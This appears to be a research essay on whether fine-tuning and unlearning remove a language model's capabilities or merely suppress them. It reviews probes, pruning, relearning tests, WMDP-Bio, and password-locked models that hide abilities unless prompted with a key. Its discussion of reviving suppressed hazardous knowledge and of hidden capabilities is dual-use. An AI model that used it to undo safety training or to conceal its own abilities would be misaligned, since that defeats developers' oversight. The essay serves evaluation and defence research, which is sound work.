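# Does fine-tuning change a language model's capabilities or only hide them? The evidence, and what it implies for latent adversarial training

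## Fine-tuning, internal representations and the question at issue

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain the network on a very large collection of text, adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes, until its predictions improve. The result is the base model. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller dataset chosen to make it follow instructions, hold a conversation or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can clearly make a model stop doing something it used to do, but it is much less clear what happens to the capability behind the old behaviour. The capability may have changed, or it may remain intact in the weights while something small keeps it from showing.

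One reason to suspect that fine-tuning only hides capabilities is that it is usually light. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, at 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a rate near the top of that range, rising to a tenth of the pretraining peak. Fine-tuning also takes much less computation than pretraining, at least for older models. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites figures for OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, in which supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took under 2% of the computation used for pretraining. But a small budget doesn't mean the change is small, and some later fine-tuning has large effects. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero,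 a 2025 model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Three training methods matter most for what follows. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes all three in terms of a prompt, a preferred response and, for two of them, a response to avoid.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token, given the prompt. In safety training, the example response to a dangerous prompt is a refusal.

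*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the starting model, which limits drift, and it needs no reinforcement learning.

Unlearning is meant to remove specified knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. One version raises the model's error on the unwanted response while lowering it on the preferred one. Others act on the model's internal activations.

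(Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses it generates itself, is the other main ingredient of current practice, according to *WildTrace* (2026).)

### A model that stopped writing plot twists

Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained a model with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with an instruction that includes a list of its features, such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. The trained model would write a story with a twist on request, and the researchers then fine-tuned it to stop. In one variant, they removed every story with a twist from the data and added the word "Twist" to the instructions of stories that had none, to train the model to ignore the request.

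Suppose the fine-tuned model, when asked for a twist, writes a story without one. Fine-tuning may have damaged whatever computation used to produce twists. Or that computation may still run, and fine-tuning has added a small adjustment after it that changes the output. Jain and colleagues list a third possibility, that fine-tuning amplifies a competing capability, such as writing a straightforward ending, which then overrides the old one. Like the adjustment, this would leave the old capability in place, so it would be no better for anyone who wanted twists gone. Damage can also be partial. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, includes a middle level at which the information inside the model is weaker but still partly recoverable.

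All of these possibilities can produce the same stories. Tests of a model's outputs can show that a capability is present, but not that it is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, makes this point. To tell the possibilities apart, researchers have to examine the model's internals or try to bring the capability back.

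### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and there is one at each token position. Simplifying the notation of Barez and colleagues a little, and leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

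$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, $a_k$ is what the attention heads in layer $k$ add and $m_k$ is what that layer's MLP adds.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one, takes a weighted mix of information from them and adds the result to the current token's stream. In "river bank", a head at "bank" can bring in information from "river" that indicates which kind of bank is meant. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers then process and enrich the gathered information within each position. An MLP maps the vector to a larger set of units called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each and projects the result back into the stream. Much of the model's factual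 recall seems to happen in the MLP layers.

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, fine-tuning could hide a capability without removing it. A late layer can add a vector that cancels what an early layer wrote. The early layer's work then leaves no trace in the output, but anyone who reads the stream between the two layers will still find it.

Much of the later evidence depends on distinguishing weights from activations. The weights are the entries of the matrices inside the heads and MLPs, and after training they stay the same whatever the prompt. Activations are the vectors that the network computes from those weights for a particular prompt, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Fine-tuning edits the weights, which changes the activations. What a model retains after fine-tuning depends on its weights, but most of the available tools examine activations.

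Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in activation space, where an activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in 4,000 dimensions. They can find a candidate direction $\phi$ by taking the average activation over prompts that involve the concept and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. The projection $\phi^\top h$ then measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation $h$, and adding or subtracting $\phi$ should push the model's output towards the concept or away from it. The direction need not line up with any single neuron, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

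This works for many concepts but fails for some. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation, but cite counterexamples in which a model spreads a concept over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal, which matters for safety training.

### Four tools

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations. To probe the story model, one would run it on stories with and without twists, record the activations near the end of each story and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Success on new stories would show only that the activations carry information about twists. The later layers may never use that information, and recognizing a twist is a different ability from writing one. Failure wouldn't prove that the information is absent,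 because it may be in a form that no linear classifier can read. A sensible check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much its accuracy drops.

Ablation deletes a component or direction from a model's computation to see what depends on it. For example, a model that reads A B C A B can predict C using attention heads that look back to what followed the earlier B. In studies of small attention-only transformers in 2021 and 2022, deleting such heads damaged the model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. The mechanism has since turned out to be more complex in larger models, though the principle carries over. Pruning is a permanent form of ablation that sets chosen weights to zero. It can also restore a behavior. If zeroing a few neurons makes the story model write twists again, those neurons were blocking a capability that still worked. If a deletion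 changes nothing, the deleted part may still matter, because a second pathway may be doing the same job.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations in one run of the model with activations saved from another. The technique is also called "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it to beginners with two landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and one token position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks, at least in that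 context. If the answer stays "Rome", the difference lay somewhere else. A serious experiment repeats this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

Relearning tests a model by training it again rather than by working on its internals directly. Researchers fine-tune the silenced story model on stories with twists and count the steps until it writes twists again. Because any competent model will learn to write twists from enough examples, Jain and colleagues compared this count with that of a control model, which was pretrained on data without twist stories and then trained on the same new examples. If the silenced model needs far fewer steps than the control, its weights must have already contained something that helped it relearn twists.

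### A test for knowledge that people want gone

Much of the research on removing knowledge that a developer might actually want out of a model relies on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each question has four choices, so random guessing scores 25%. The evaluator takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as its answer. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions in WMDP-Bio.

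The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous material. The public version leaves out questions that its developers judged too sensitive to publish. In a later check, models scored about the same on 122 of the withheld biology questions as on the public ones, which is decent evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge. The paper interprets a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A high score doesn't mean a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

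A model will score near 25% whether it has lost the knowledge or still has it but no longer uses it to answer. In 2024, Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, an open model. Its WMDP-Bio score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. To check whether the knowledge was still there, they used linear probes on the unlearned models, which did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that break a model's defences on a larger model. The search succeeded within 50 steps before unlearning, but after unlearning it still produced gibberish at 2,500 steps, though they tried this on just one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. They concluded that the method did more than mask the information.

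Neither of those checks involved training the model further. Later reviews are more doubtful about unlearning in general. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) discusses findings that many methods designed to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still describes true forgetting in large language models as an open challenge.

### Who can train the model further

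Whether fine-tuning removes a capability or only hides it may hardly matter to someone who only types prompts into a finished product, as long as the model reliably declines to answer. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* ties its levels of forgetting to kinds of attacker on this basis. Suppression can hold against people who only send ordinary prompts, but only true forgetting would hold against everyone, including people who have the weights.

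Anyone who downloads an openly released model can fine-tune it however they like, and companies that keep their weights private sometimes let customers fine-tune through an interface. Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task could also remove a safety mechanism by accident, if that mechanism is only a layer over a capability that still works.

Removing hazardous knowledge wouldn't make a model permanently safe, because anyone who can train the model can also teach it that knowledge. Li and colleagues note that even if hazardous text is filtered out of the pretraining data, users may restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. This takes more work if the weights no longer contain the information. A would-be misuser then has to find it, turn it into training data and pay for the training, and someone who could do all that may not have needed the model much.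 If the weights still contain the information, the new training only has to undo whatever blocks it. A few examples might be enough, and they might not even have to contain the dangerous material.

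## What it means to remove, hide or wrap a capability

Jain and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning may minimally transform an unwanted capability (by negating its result, for example), delete it, or amplify a different one. We can't distinguish these outcomes from the model's outputs, so a definition that separates them has to refer to something else, such as what we can find in the model's activations or what its weights contain. These two criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

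### Capabilities and wrappers

Jain and colleagues split each input $x$ into an identifier $x_i$, which indicates the capability the model should use, and the material $x_d$ to use it on. In a request to count the a's in "abcab", the instruction is the identifier and the string is the material. A capability $C$ is a function $f_C$ from material to correct answers. A model $M$ with $L$ layers possesses $C$ if, for every input whose identifier calls for $C$, there is a layer $\ell \le L$ at which

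$$\mathrm{Read}_\ell(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)$$

where $\mathrm{Read}_\ell$ is a linear readout of the activations at layer $\ell$. A model that has the right count in a middle layer and then prints a wrong number still possesses the capability. So a capability is a mapping from inputs to correct outputs that the model computes internally, whether or not it shows in the final output.

The definition applies only over a stated range of inputs. An 8-bit adder can add, but not numbers that need more than eight bits, and a language model may recognize the sentiment of a passage in one language but not in another. Jain and colleagues also call the definition idealized, since a real model can have a capability and still make mistakes.

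Suppose fine-tuning turns $f_C$, which the model can already compute, into $g \circ f_C$, so that the model applies a new function $g$ to the output of $f_C$. Suppose also that this gives the right answer on every fine-tuning example. The capability $C$ is strongly relevant to the new task if $g \circ f_C$ also gives the right answer across the whole range of inputs that the examples represent, and only weakly relevant otherwise. For example, if the task is to continue a film review in keeping with its tone, recognizing sentiment is strongly relevant, but spotting negative words is only weakly relevant because "definitely not bad" may begin a favourable review.

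In a clearer example, a developer takes a model that can already count a's and fine-tunes it to count b's, using strings that always contain exactly one more b than a. The model can get every example right by counting the a's and applying $g(n) = n + 1$, without learning to count b's. If it does this, it will fail on any string that breaks the pattern.

Here $g$ is a wrapper, a small transformation that takes an intact pretrained capability as input and changes the output. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper when they can locate it in particular components, often in the later half of the network. They say the capability has "revived" if the old performance returns when they delete those components or train the model to forget them. A gate is a wrapper that acts only on certain inputs, such as requests the model classifies as harmful.

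### Information in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard, and they apply it to the weights. Let $Y$ be the answer to some question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ an unlearning procedure. Then $U$ fully removes the information about $Y$ if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Mutual information, $I$, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (it was) or 1949. In each of two imagined worlds that differ only in this date, a developer trains a model on that world's texts and then applies $U$. The final weights will vary because training involves chance, but that variation must not depend on the date. The mutual information is zero if someone with unlimited skill and computing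 power, given the weights, can do no better than guess at random which world the model came from, and one bit if they can always tell, assuming the two dates started out equally likely.

Under this criterion, avoiding the right answer isn't enough. A model that rates 1948 as much less likely than 1949 will never say 1948, but anyone can recover the date by picking the year with the unusually low probability. Kaleem (2026) found something like this in *Compared to What?*, which taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, unlearned some of them, and compared the results with models that had never seen those people. Every unlearned model gave the true city a far lower probability than the never-taught models did. On the larger model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the never-taught average was a log-probability of −11.4, against about −70 for some of the unlearned versions. General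 damage to the model explained only part of the drop. A model that had never learned the true city would not systematically rank it below the others.

The idea is older than language-model unlearning. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, required that anything computed from the scrubbed weights look just as it would for a network that had never seen the data. They also noted that information is normally a property of random variables, whereas a finished model is one fixed set of numbers. The criterion therefore applies to a procedure, over all the models it might have produced, and nobody can verify it by inspecting one model's weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that different batches of data can produce the same training step, so the same weights can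 come from a dataset that contains a given item and from one that doesn't. They concluded that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms.

Deeb and Roger restrict their criterion to facts that nobody could realistically guess. General knowledge is enough to tell that the WHO wasn't founded a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to remove that knowledge. The criterion is harder to apply to skills. The ability to write code has no single $Y$, and Deeb and Roger say their evaluation doesn't cover it, because learning part of the skill helps with the rest. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar limit. A developer can leave particular documents out of the training data, but a general concept such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule is a pattern across many documents, and a model may still learn it by generalizing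 from the rest. For a skill, the closest workable standard is probably a comparison with a control model that never had it.

Removing a capability means changing the weights so that they no longer carry the information behind it. Suppressing a capability stops it from showing in outputs while the information stays in the weights. Ways to suppress a capability include adding a wrapper, strengthening a competing capability, and corrupting the activations that the capability depends on. RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues released with the WMDP benchmark, takes the third approach by pushing activations on unwanted text towards a random vector. Afterwards, a linear readout may not get the answer from any layer, so the model would no longer possess the capability as Jain and colleagues define it. The weights could still contain everything needed to rebuild the capability.

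### What each test can show

Kaleem's study includes models whose internal state is known. To build a suppressed model, Kaleem froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones to unlearn the facts, so the lower layers must still encode them. If a test can't distinguish this model from one that was never taught the facts, we can't use it to establish that knowledge has been removed.

Tests of output behaviour barely separated the two models. Kaleem scored each test by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than in the other, so 0.5 means no separation. Direct and paraphrased questions scored 0.51 to 0.58. Correct answers are still good evidence of a capability if the prompt didn't supply it, but wrong answers may depend on the wording. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearning mostly suppressed the standard wording of an answer. When the researchers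 supplied that wording and left the model to fill in the name, it produced the supposedly forgotten name about 90% of the time. Stronger prompting doesn't establish whether a capability is gone either. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model that revealed nothing under jailbreaks, other prompting attacks or reduced numerical precision, although further training could restore what it had lost.

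Linear probes did better, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91 on the suppressed models. But a probe can succeed by learning the task itself, so it should also be retrained on random labels to see how far its accuracy drops. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) calls this drop selectivity. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones reveals little about the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted significant information even from randomized networks, so a model that never learned the capability is a better baseline than random labels.

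When a probe fails, the weights may still hold the knowledge but no longer turn it into a signal the probe can read. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do badly on RMU models that people can still jailbreak. In Kaleem's tests, probes scored 10% on an RMU model, the same as on a model that was never taught the information. Yet after retraining on half of the people it had been trained to forget, the RMU model improved on the other half much more than the never-taught model did (AUROC 0.82). The near-chance probe results that Li and colleagues reported in 2024 are therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

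Pruning can reveal knowledge that a probe misses. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that pruning substantially restored unlearned WMDP knowledge that didn't show up under the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. But researchers choose what to prune by how much it helps on the old task, and that search is a kind of training, so it might build the skill instead of uncovering it. Belinkov mentions a probe that is trained entirely by learning which weights to switch off. Deleting five neurons is unlikely to build a new skill, but learning a mask over millions of weights might. If pruning doesn't restore a skill, that is also weak evidence that the skill is gone. The suppression may be spread across the network, or it may consist of changed values that deletion can't restore, such as a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.8 to −0.8 and that pruning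 can only set to zero.

Relearning speed comes closest to testing the weights themselves, though Deeb and Roger stress that it means little without a baseline. Adding a control can change the conclusion in either direction. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with generators retrained without the unwanted images. The unlearned models all relearned less than the retrained control on handwritten digits, but all relearned more on faces.

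Slow relearning can also mislead, because a broken model learns slowly. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), RMU models regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, which could be mistaken for robust removal. Some methods aim to make fine-tuning harder, and these could slow relearning without removing anything.

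### The recovery fraction

Take an invented case. A model scores 80% on a four-choice test, and unlearning brings it down to 25%, which is chance. After 20 steps of further training it scores 69%. A control model that never had the knowledge goes from 25% to 36% in the same 20 steps. The recovery fraction is the share of the lost performance that relearning restores:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{relearned}} - A_{\text{suppressed}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{suppressed}}} = \frac{69 - 25}{80 - 25} = 80\%$$

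The same calculation for the control gives $(36 - 25)/(80 - 25) = 20\%$. A model that doesn't know the material therefore learns a fifth of it in 20 steps, and something already in the unlearned model's weights probably accounts for most of the rest of that model's recovery. Setting the zero point at the control's final score instead gives $(69 - 36)/(80 - 36) = 75\%$ for the unlearned model.

The recovery fraction must be reported with the number of steps, because after 2,000 steps both models might score 80%, and the test would no longer distinguish them. Raw gains are also hard to interpret when models begin at different accuracies, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). A poorly suppressed model that goes from 60% to 75% gains only 15 points, but its recovery fraction is 75%.

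Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" is a different quantity: the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original stayed at 80%, the invented model would get 69/80, or 86%, and the ignorant control would get 45%. Even a model that relearned nothing would get 31%, because correct guesses count toward the rate. To limit how much the retraining teaches the model the answers, they test it on facts that the retraining data leaves out.

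### Three hard cases

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. By their definition, a model "exhibits" a capability if it performs well on representative inputs, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A reasonable prompt can't effectively supply the capability. For example, it can tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. The password contains no translations, so a locked model that hides its ability to translate still possesses it.

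The answer is less certain under the readout definition. The model may compute the good answer every time and degrade it at the end when the password is missing, in which case a probe should find the good answer. Or it may check for the password first and, when it is missing, never compute the good answer, so a probe would find nothing in any layer. The knowledge is in the weights either way, so a gate is suppressing it. In those 2024 tests, mostly on models with about 7 billion weights, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations.

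Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypted every weight of some small image classifiers. The right key restored full accuracy. With a wrong key the networks guessed at random, and retraining them on 10% of the original data didn't get them past guessing. Encryption with a known key removes nothing, because it is exactly reversible and so leaves $I(U(\theta); Y)$ unchanged, though the model would seem to have lost everything to anyone without the key. A secret, truly random key as long as the weights would be different, because the encrypted file would then carry no information without the key. Known-key encryption isn't a wrapper either, because no intact capability is running underneath.

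This is uncomfortable for the mutual-information criterion, which takes no account of how hard the information is to get. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the same complaint about information theory in general, using intercepted messages in code. They replace mutual information with

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

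where $\mathcal V$ is the set of prediction methods available to the reader, and $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average prediction error, measured as log loss, that those methods can achieve without $X$ or with it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear functions of the activations, it is close to what a linear probe measures. An attacker who can afford 500 steps of fine-tuning is somewhere in between. For safety, it may be enough that the information is unusable by anyone likely to try, which is a weaker property than removal, and Deeb and Roger accept as much. Their worry is that people overestimate how hard the information is to reach.

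Suppose a developer really removes Portuguese from a model that also knows Spanish and Italian. The model will relearn Portuguese quickly, because most of what it needs is shared with those two languages. A control that knew no Romance language would learn Portuguese far more slowly, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that Portuguese had only been hidden. The right control knows Spanish and Italian but has never seen Portuguese. If the unlearned model is no faster than that control, its quick relearning is not evidence that Portuguese was hidden. Choosing which related skills the control should have takes judgment, and the right choice won't be obvious for a subject like biology.

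### Between wrapping and editing

If $f_C$ gives a different result for every input, we can write any function as $g \circ f_C$ by letting $g$ undo $f_C$ and start afresh. The formula alone therefore doesn't distinguish a wrapper from a complete replacement. $g$ is a wrapper if it is small compared with $f_C$ and leaves $f_C$ intact, and both conditions are matters of degree. At one end, fine-tuning adds one to a count in the last layer and changes nothing before it. At the other, it rewrites the early layers so thoroughly that no trace of the old count remains, which is a real edit. In between, it may change a few middle layers so that the old count is still readable but less accurate, or readable only for short strings.

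Kaleem's results include models in this middle ground. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is an unlearning method that trains a model to make unwanted answers less probable than in the original model. On Qwen3, it suppressed the forgotten cities in the middle layers as well as at the output, so it did more than add a late wrapper. On a scale where 0 is a never-taught model and 1 is a reference model that has the facts, the NPO models scored between 0.01 and 0.11 on probes in a layer three quarters of the way up, and between 0.70 and 0.84 when measured by relearning. These were small models with single-word facts, and Kaleem had only one never-taught model for the relearning comparison, so the exact scores may not mean much. But the large gap suggests that fine-tuning can thoroughly change what a model computes while leaving most of what it needs to relearn the facts.

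## Small models whose capabilities are known in advance

Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell what fine-tuning changed. In 2023, Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting mainly on small models whose capabilities they had chosen. They knew what each model could compute and, in some cases, exactly which weights computed it.

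### Compiled transformers and artificial grammars

Some of these models never went through pretraining. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. Jain and colleagues used it to build a three-block transformer that counts the a's in a string of letters. Its method is easy to see because the tokens in the string attend only to the a's, and this attention pattern would change if fine-tuning replaced the method with another. They also compiled a transformer that finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first block and selecting the correct one in its last.

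But compiled weights, unlike trained ones, are so sparse that the researchers had to add a little random noise before fine-tuning would run smoothly. So they also trained models of about 3 million weights from scratch, on strings of a's, b's and c's generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar. This is a set of rules that randomly expand a starting symbol into longer sequences until only letters remain. The models learned five kinds of task, such as counting a letter or finding where it occurs for the sixth time. Tokens at the start of each string specified the task, such as counting the a's among the string's last 40 letters.

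### A shortcut for counting b's

In the main experiment, a grammar model that could count a's perfectly was fine-tuned to count b's. Some or all of the fine-tuning strings were designed to have exactly one more b than a, so that the model could use the shortcut of counting the a's and adding one.

Jain and colleagues also varied how often the pretraining data included requests to count b's. At the low setting, these made up only 0.1% of requests, and the model counted b's correctly just 27% of the time before fine-tuning. The closest capability it had was counting a's, which is only weakly relevant to counting b's. At the high setting, they made up 30% of requests and the model was already 99.9% accurate, so it had a strongly relevant capability.

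In this 2023 test, a low-setting model saw the pattern in every fine-tuning string, with a learning rate a tenth of the pretraining average. After 10,000 steps, it counted b's with 100% accuracy on strings with the pattern and 0% on strings without it. Its accuracy at counting a's on strings without the pattern fell from 100% to 17.5%. The model could hardly have counted b's correctly only on strings with the pattern unless it was still counting a's, even though its outputs alone would suggest that it had mostly forgotten how.

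The same starting model learned to count b's properly, with 99.8% accuracy, if none of the fine-tuning strings had the pattern. High-setting models mostly did not use the shortcut. Their accuracy on strings without the pattern stayed at 100% even when 80% of the training strings had it. When every training string had the pattern, they used the shortcut too, and their accuracy on strings without it fell to 19.6%.

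### Finding the old count inside the model

To look for a wrapper, Jain and colleagues pruned the fine-tuned models. They gave each neuron (here, one row of a weight matrix) a score

$$s_i = \theta_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_a}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the neuron's weights and $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the model's loss on the old task of counting a's. Setting $\theta_i$ to zero changes that loss by roughly $-s_i$, so the neurons with the highest scores are the ones whose removal should help the old task most.

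In low-setting models fine-tuned at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy on the new task. In the compiled counting model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by over 60%, provided the fine-tuning data had contained the pattern. The researchers checked that the pruned model still gave a range of different counts, since a model that always gives one common answer can also gain accuracy. Because the deletions were so small, the most likely explanation is that the counter was there all along, with a wrapper after it.

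Linear probes gave similar results. Jain and colleagues trained a probe on the output of each of the model's six blocks, and in most conditions the number of a's could be predicted from them about as well as in the model before fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped only in a low-setting model fine-tuned at the larger of two learning rates.

They also built a small imitation of a jailbreak. During pretraining, the model learned three tokens that all meant "count". One appeared with all three letters, and the other two appeared only with a. The researchers then used the first token to fine-tune the model to count b's. Afterwards the model failed to count a's when prompted with that token, but it counted them perfectly when prompted with either of the others, provided its pretraining had included enough counting of b's. Fine-tuning had tied the new behaviour to the token used in training. Probes could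 still read the number of a's in the middle layers even when the model gave the wrong answer.

### Reverse fine-tuning

In reverse fine-tuning, a form of relearning, researchers fine-tune a model on a new task and then retrain it on the old one. Jain and colleagues used a smaller learning rate for the second step than for the first, so that retraining could do little more than uncover capabilities the model already had. Their control was a model trained from scratch to count b's, which then had to learn to count a's for the first time.

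In these 2023 tests, high-setting models were counting a's again within about 100 to 1,000 steps, while low-setting models took about 3,000. The control took 4,500 steps, and only with the larger of the two learning rates.

The high-setting result shows a big difference, but these models were trained on all three letters in pretraining, and that general training may account for some of their speed. The low-setting result is much weaker, because 3,000 steps isn't far from 4,500. Relearning alone would be weak evidence that the low-setting models had kept the old capability. Pruning and probes provide better evidence for them.

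None of this fine-tuning was designed to remove the old capability, so the researchers also tried to remove it. They trained models to give the number of b's when prompted for the number of a's. These models relearned the correct answer about as fast as the other fine-tuned models, and probes could still recover the number of a's.

### Story models that relearned plot twists

Jain and colleagues also used TinyStories models, whose task is closer to writing ordinary English than counting letters is. They tried three changes to the data: removing stories with twists, removing them and adding "Twist" to other stories' instructions, and removing them and replacing "Foreshadowing" with "Twist" wherever it appeared in the instructions. They then trained all the models, including the control, only on stories with twists, and used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier to judge what the models wrote.

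| How the model learned to avoid twists | Learning rate | Before relearning | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering, "Twist" added | higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering, "Foreshadowing" changed to "Twist" | higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering only | lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering, "Twist" added | lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
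| Filtering, "Foreshadowing" changed to "Twist" | lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control, never trained on twists | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

*Share of stories with a twist during relearning, from Jain and colleagues (2023).*

Four of the six fine-tuned models were still writing plenty of twists before relearning began, so they never really lost the behaviour. It is fairer to compare the control with the other two, which also started at 12%. (That 12% may be close to zero, since the classifier was only 92% accurate.) The one fine-tuned at the higher learning rate relearned faster than the control, reaching 56% after 30 steps while the control reached 31%. By 3,000 steps the control had reached 81%, level with one of these two models and ahead of the other.

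The individual percentages are unreliable. All but one are multiples of 1/16, after rounding, which suggests that most come from only 16 stories. If so, 56% against 31% means nine stories against five, which could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all six fine-tuned models being ahead of the control at both 30 and 300 steps, although four of them had a head start. The models' loss on stories with twists is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a classifier's labels for a handful of samples. For the fine-tuned models, this loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

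After fine-tuning at the lower rate, probes for whether a story contained a twist also worked nearly as well as before. They worked slightly less well at the higher rate and clearly worse on the control.

### Where the wrapper account fails

Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It did in some of their experiments, depending on the learning rate and on whether the data contained a shortcut.

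The clearest results are in the compiled counting model, also from 2023. When none of the fine-tuning strings had the pattern, a model fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001 still attended to the a's. But it had barely learned the new task, with 27% accuracy on b's, so the survival of the old capability is no evidence for a wrapper. At a learning rate of 0.01, the model counted b's with 99% accuracy and a's with 0%, and it now attended to both letters. Reverse fine-tuning at a tiny learning rate still revived the old capability. This is a much better example of a capability that had disappeared from the outputs but survived inside the model.

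At a learning rate of 0.1, the old attention pattern broke down and the model learned to count b's in a different way. Reverse fine-tuning at 0.001 did not restore the original capability. But when every string contained the pattern, the model kept attending to the a's even at 0.1, because the old counter always gave the right answer and fine-tuning therefore put no pressure on the model to learn a new one.

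A learning rate that preserves one capability may damage another. In the compiled model that finds the fifth-largest letter, a rate of 0.001 disrupted the sorting step, though the same rate had left the counter intact. The rate had to drop to 0.0001 before fine-tuning preserved the sorting and changed only the reading step.

The tools gave conflicting results on the grammar models. After low-setting models were fine-tuned at the highest learning rate, pruning revealed a wrapper only if every training string had contained the pattern, and probes read the number of a's less accurately. But reverse fine-tuning revived the capability whether or not the data had contained the pattern. Kaleem's unlearned models also did badly on probes but relearned quickly. In both cases, fine-tuning seems to have disrupted the computation while leaving much of what the model needed to rebuild it.

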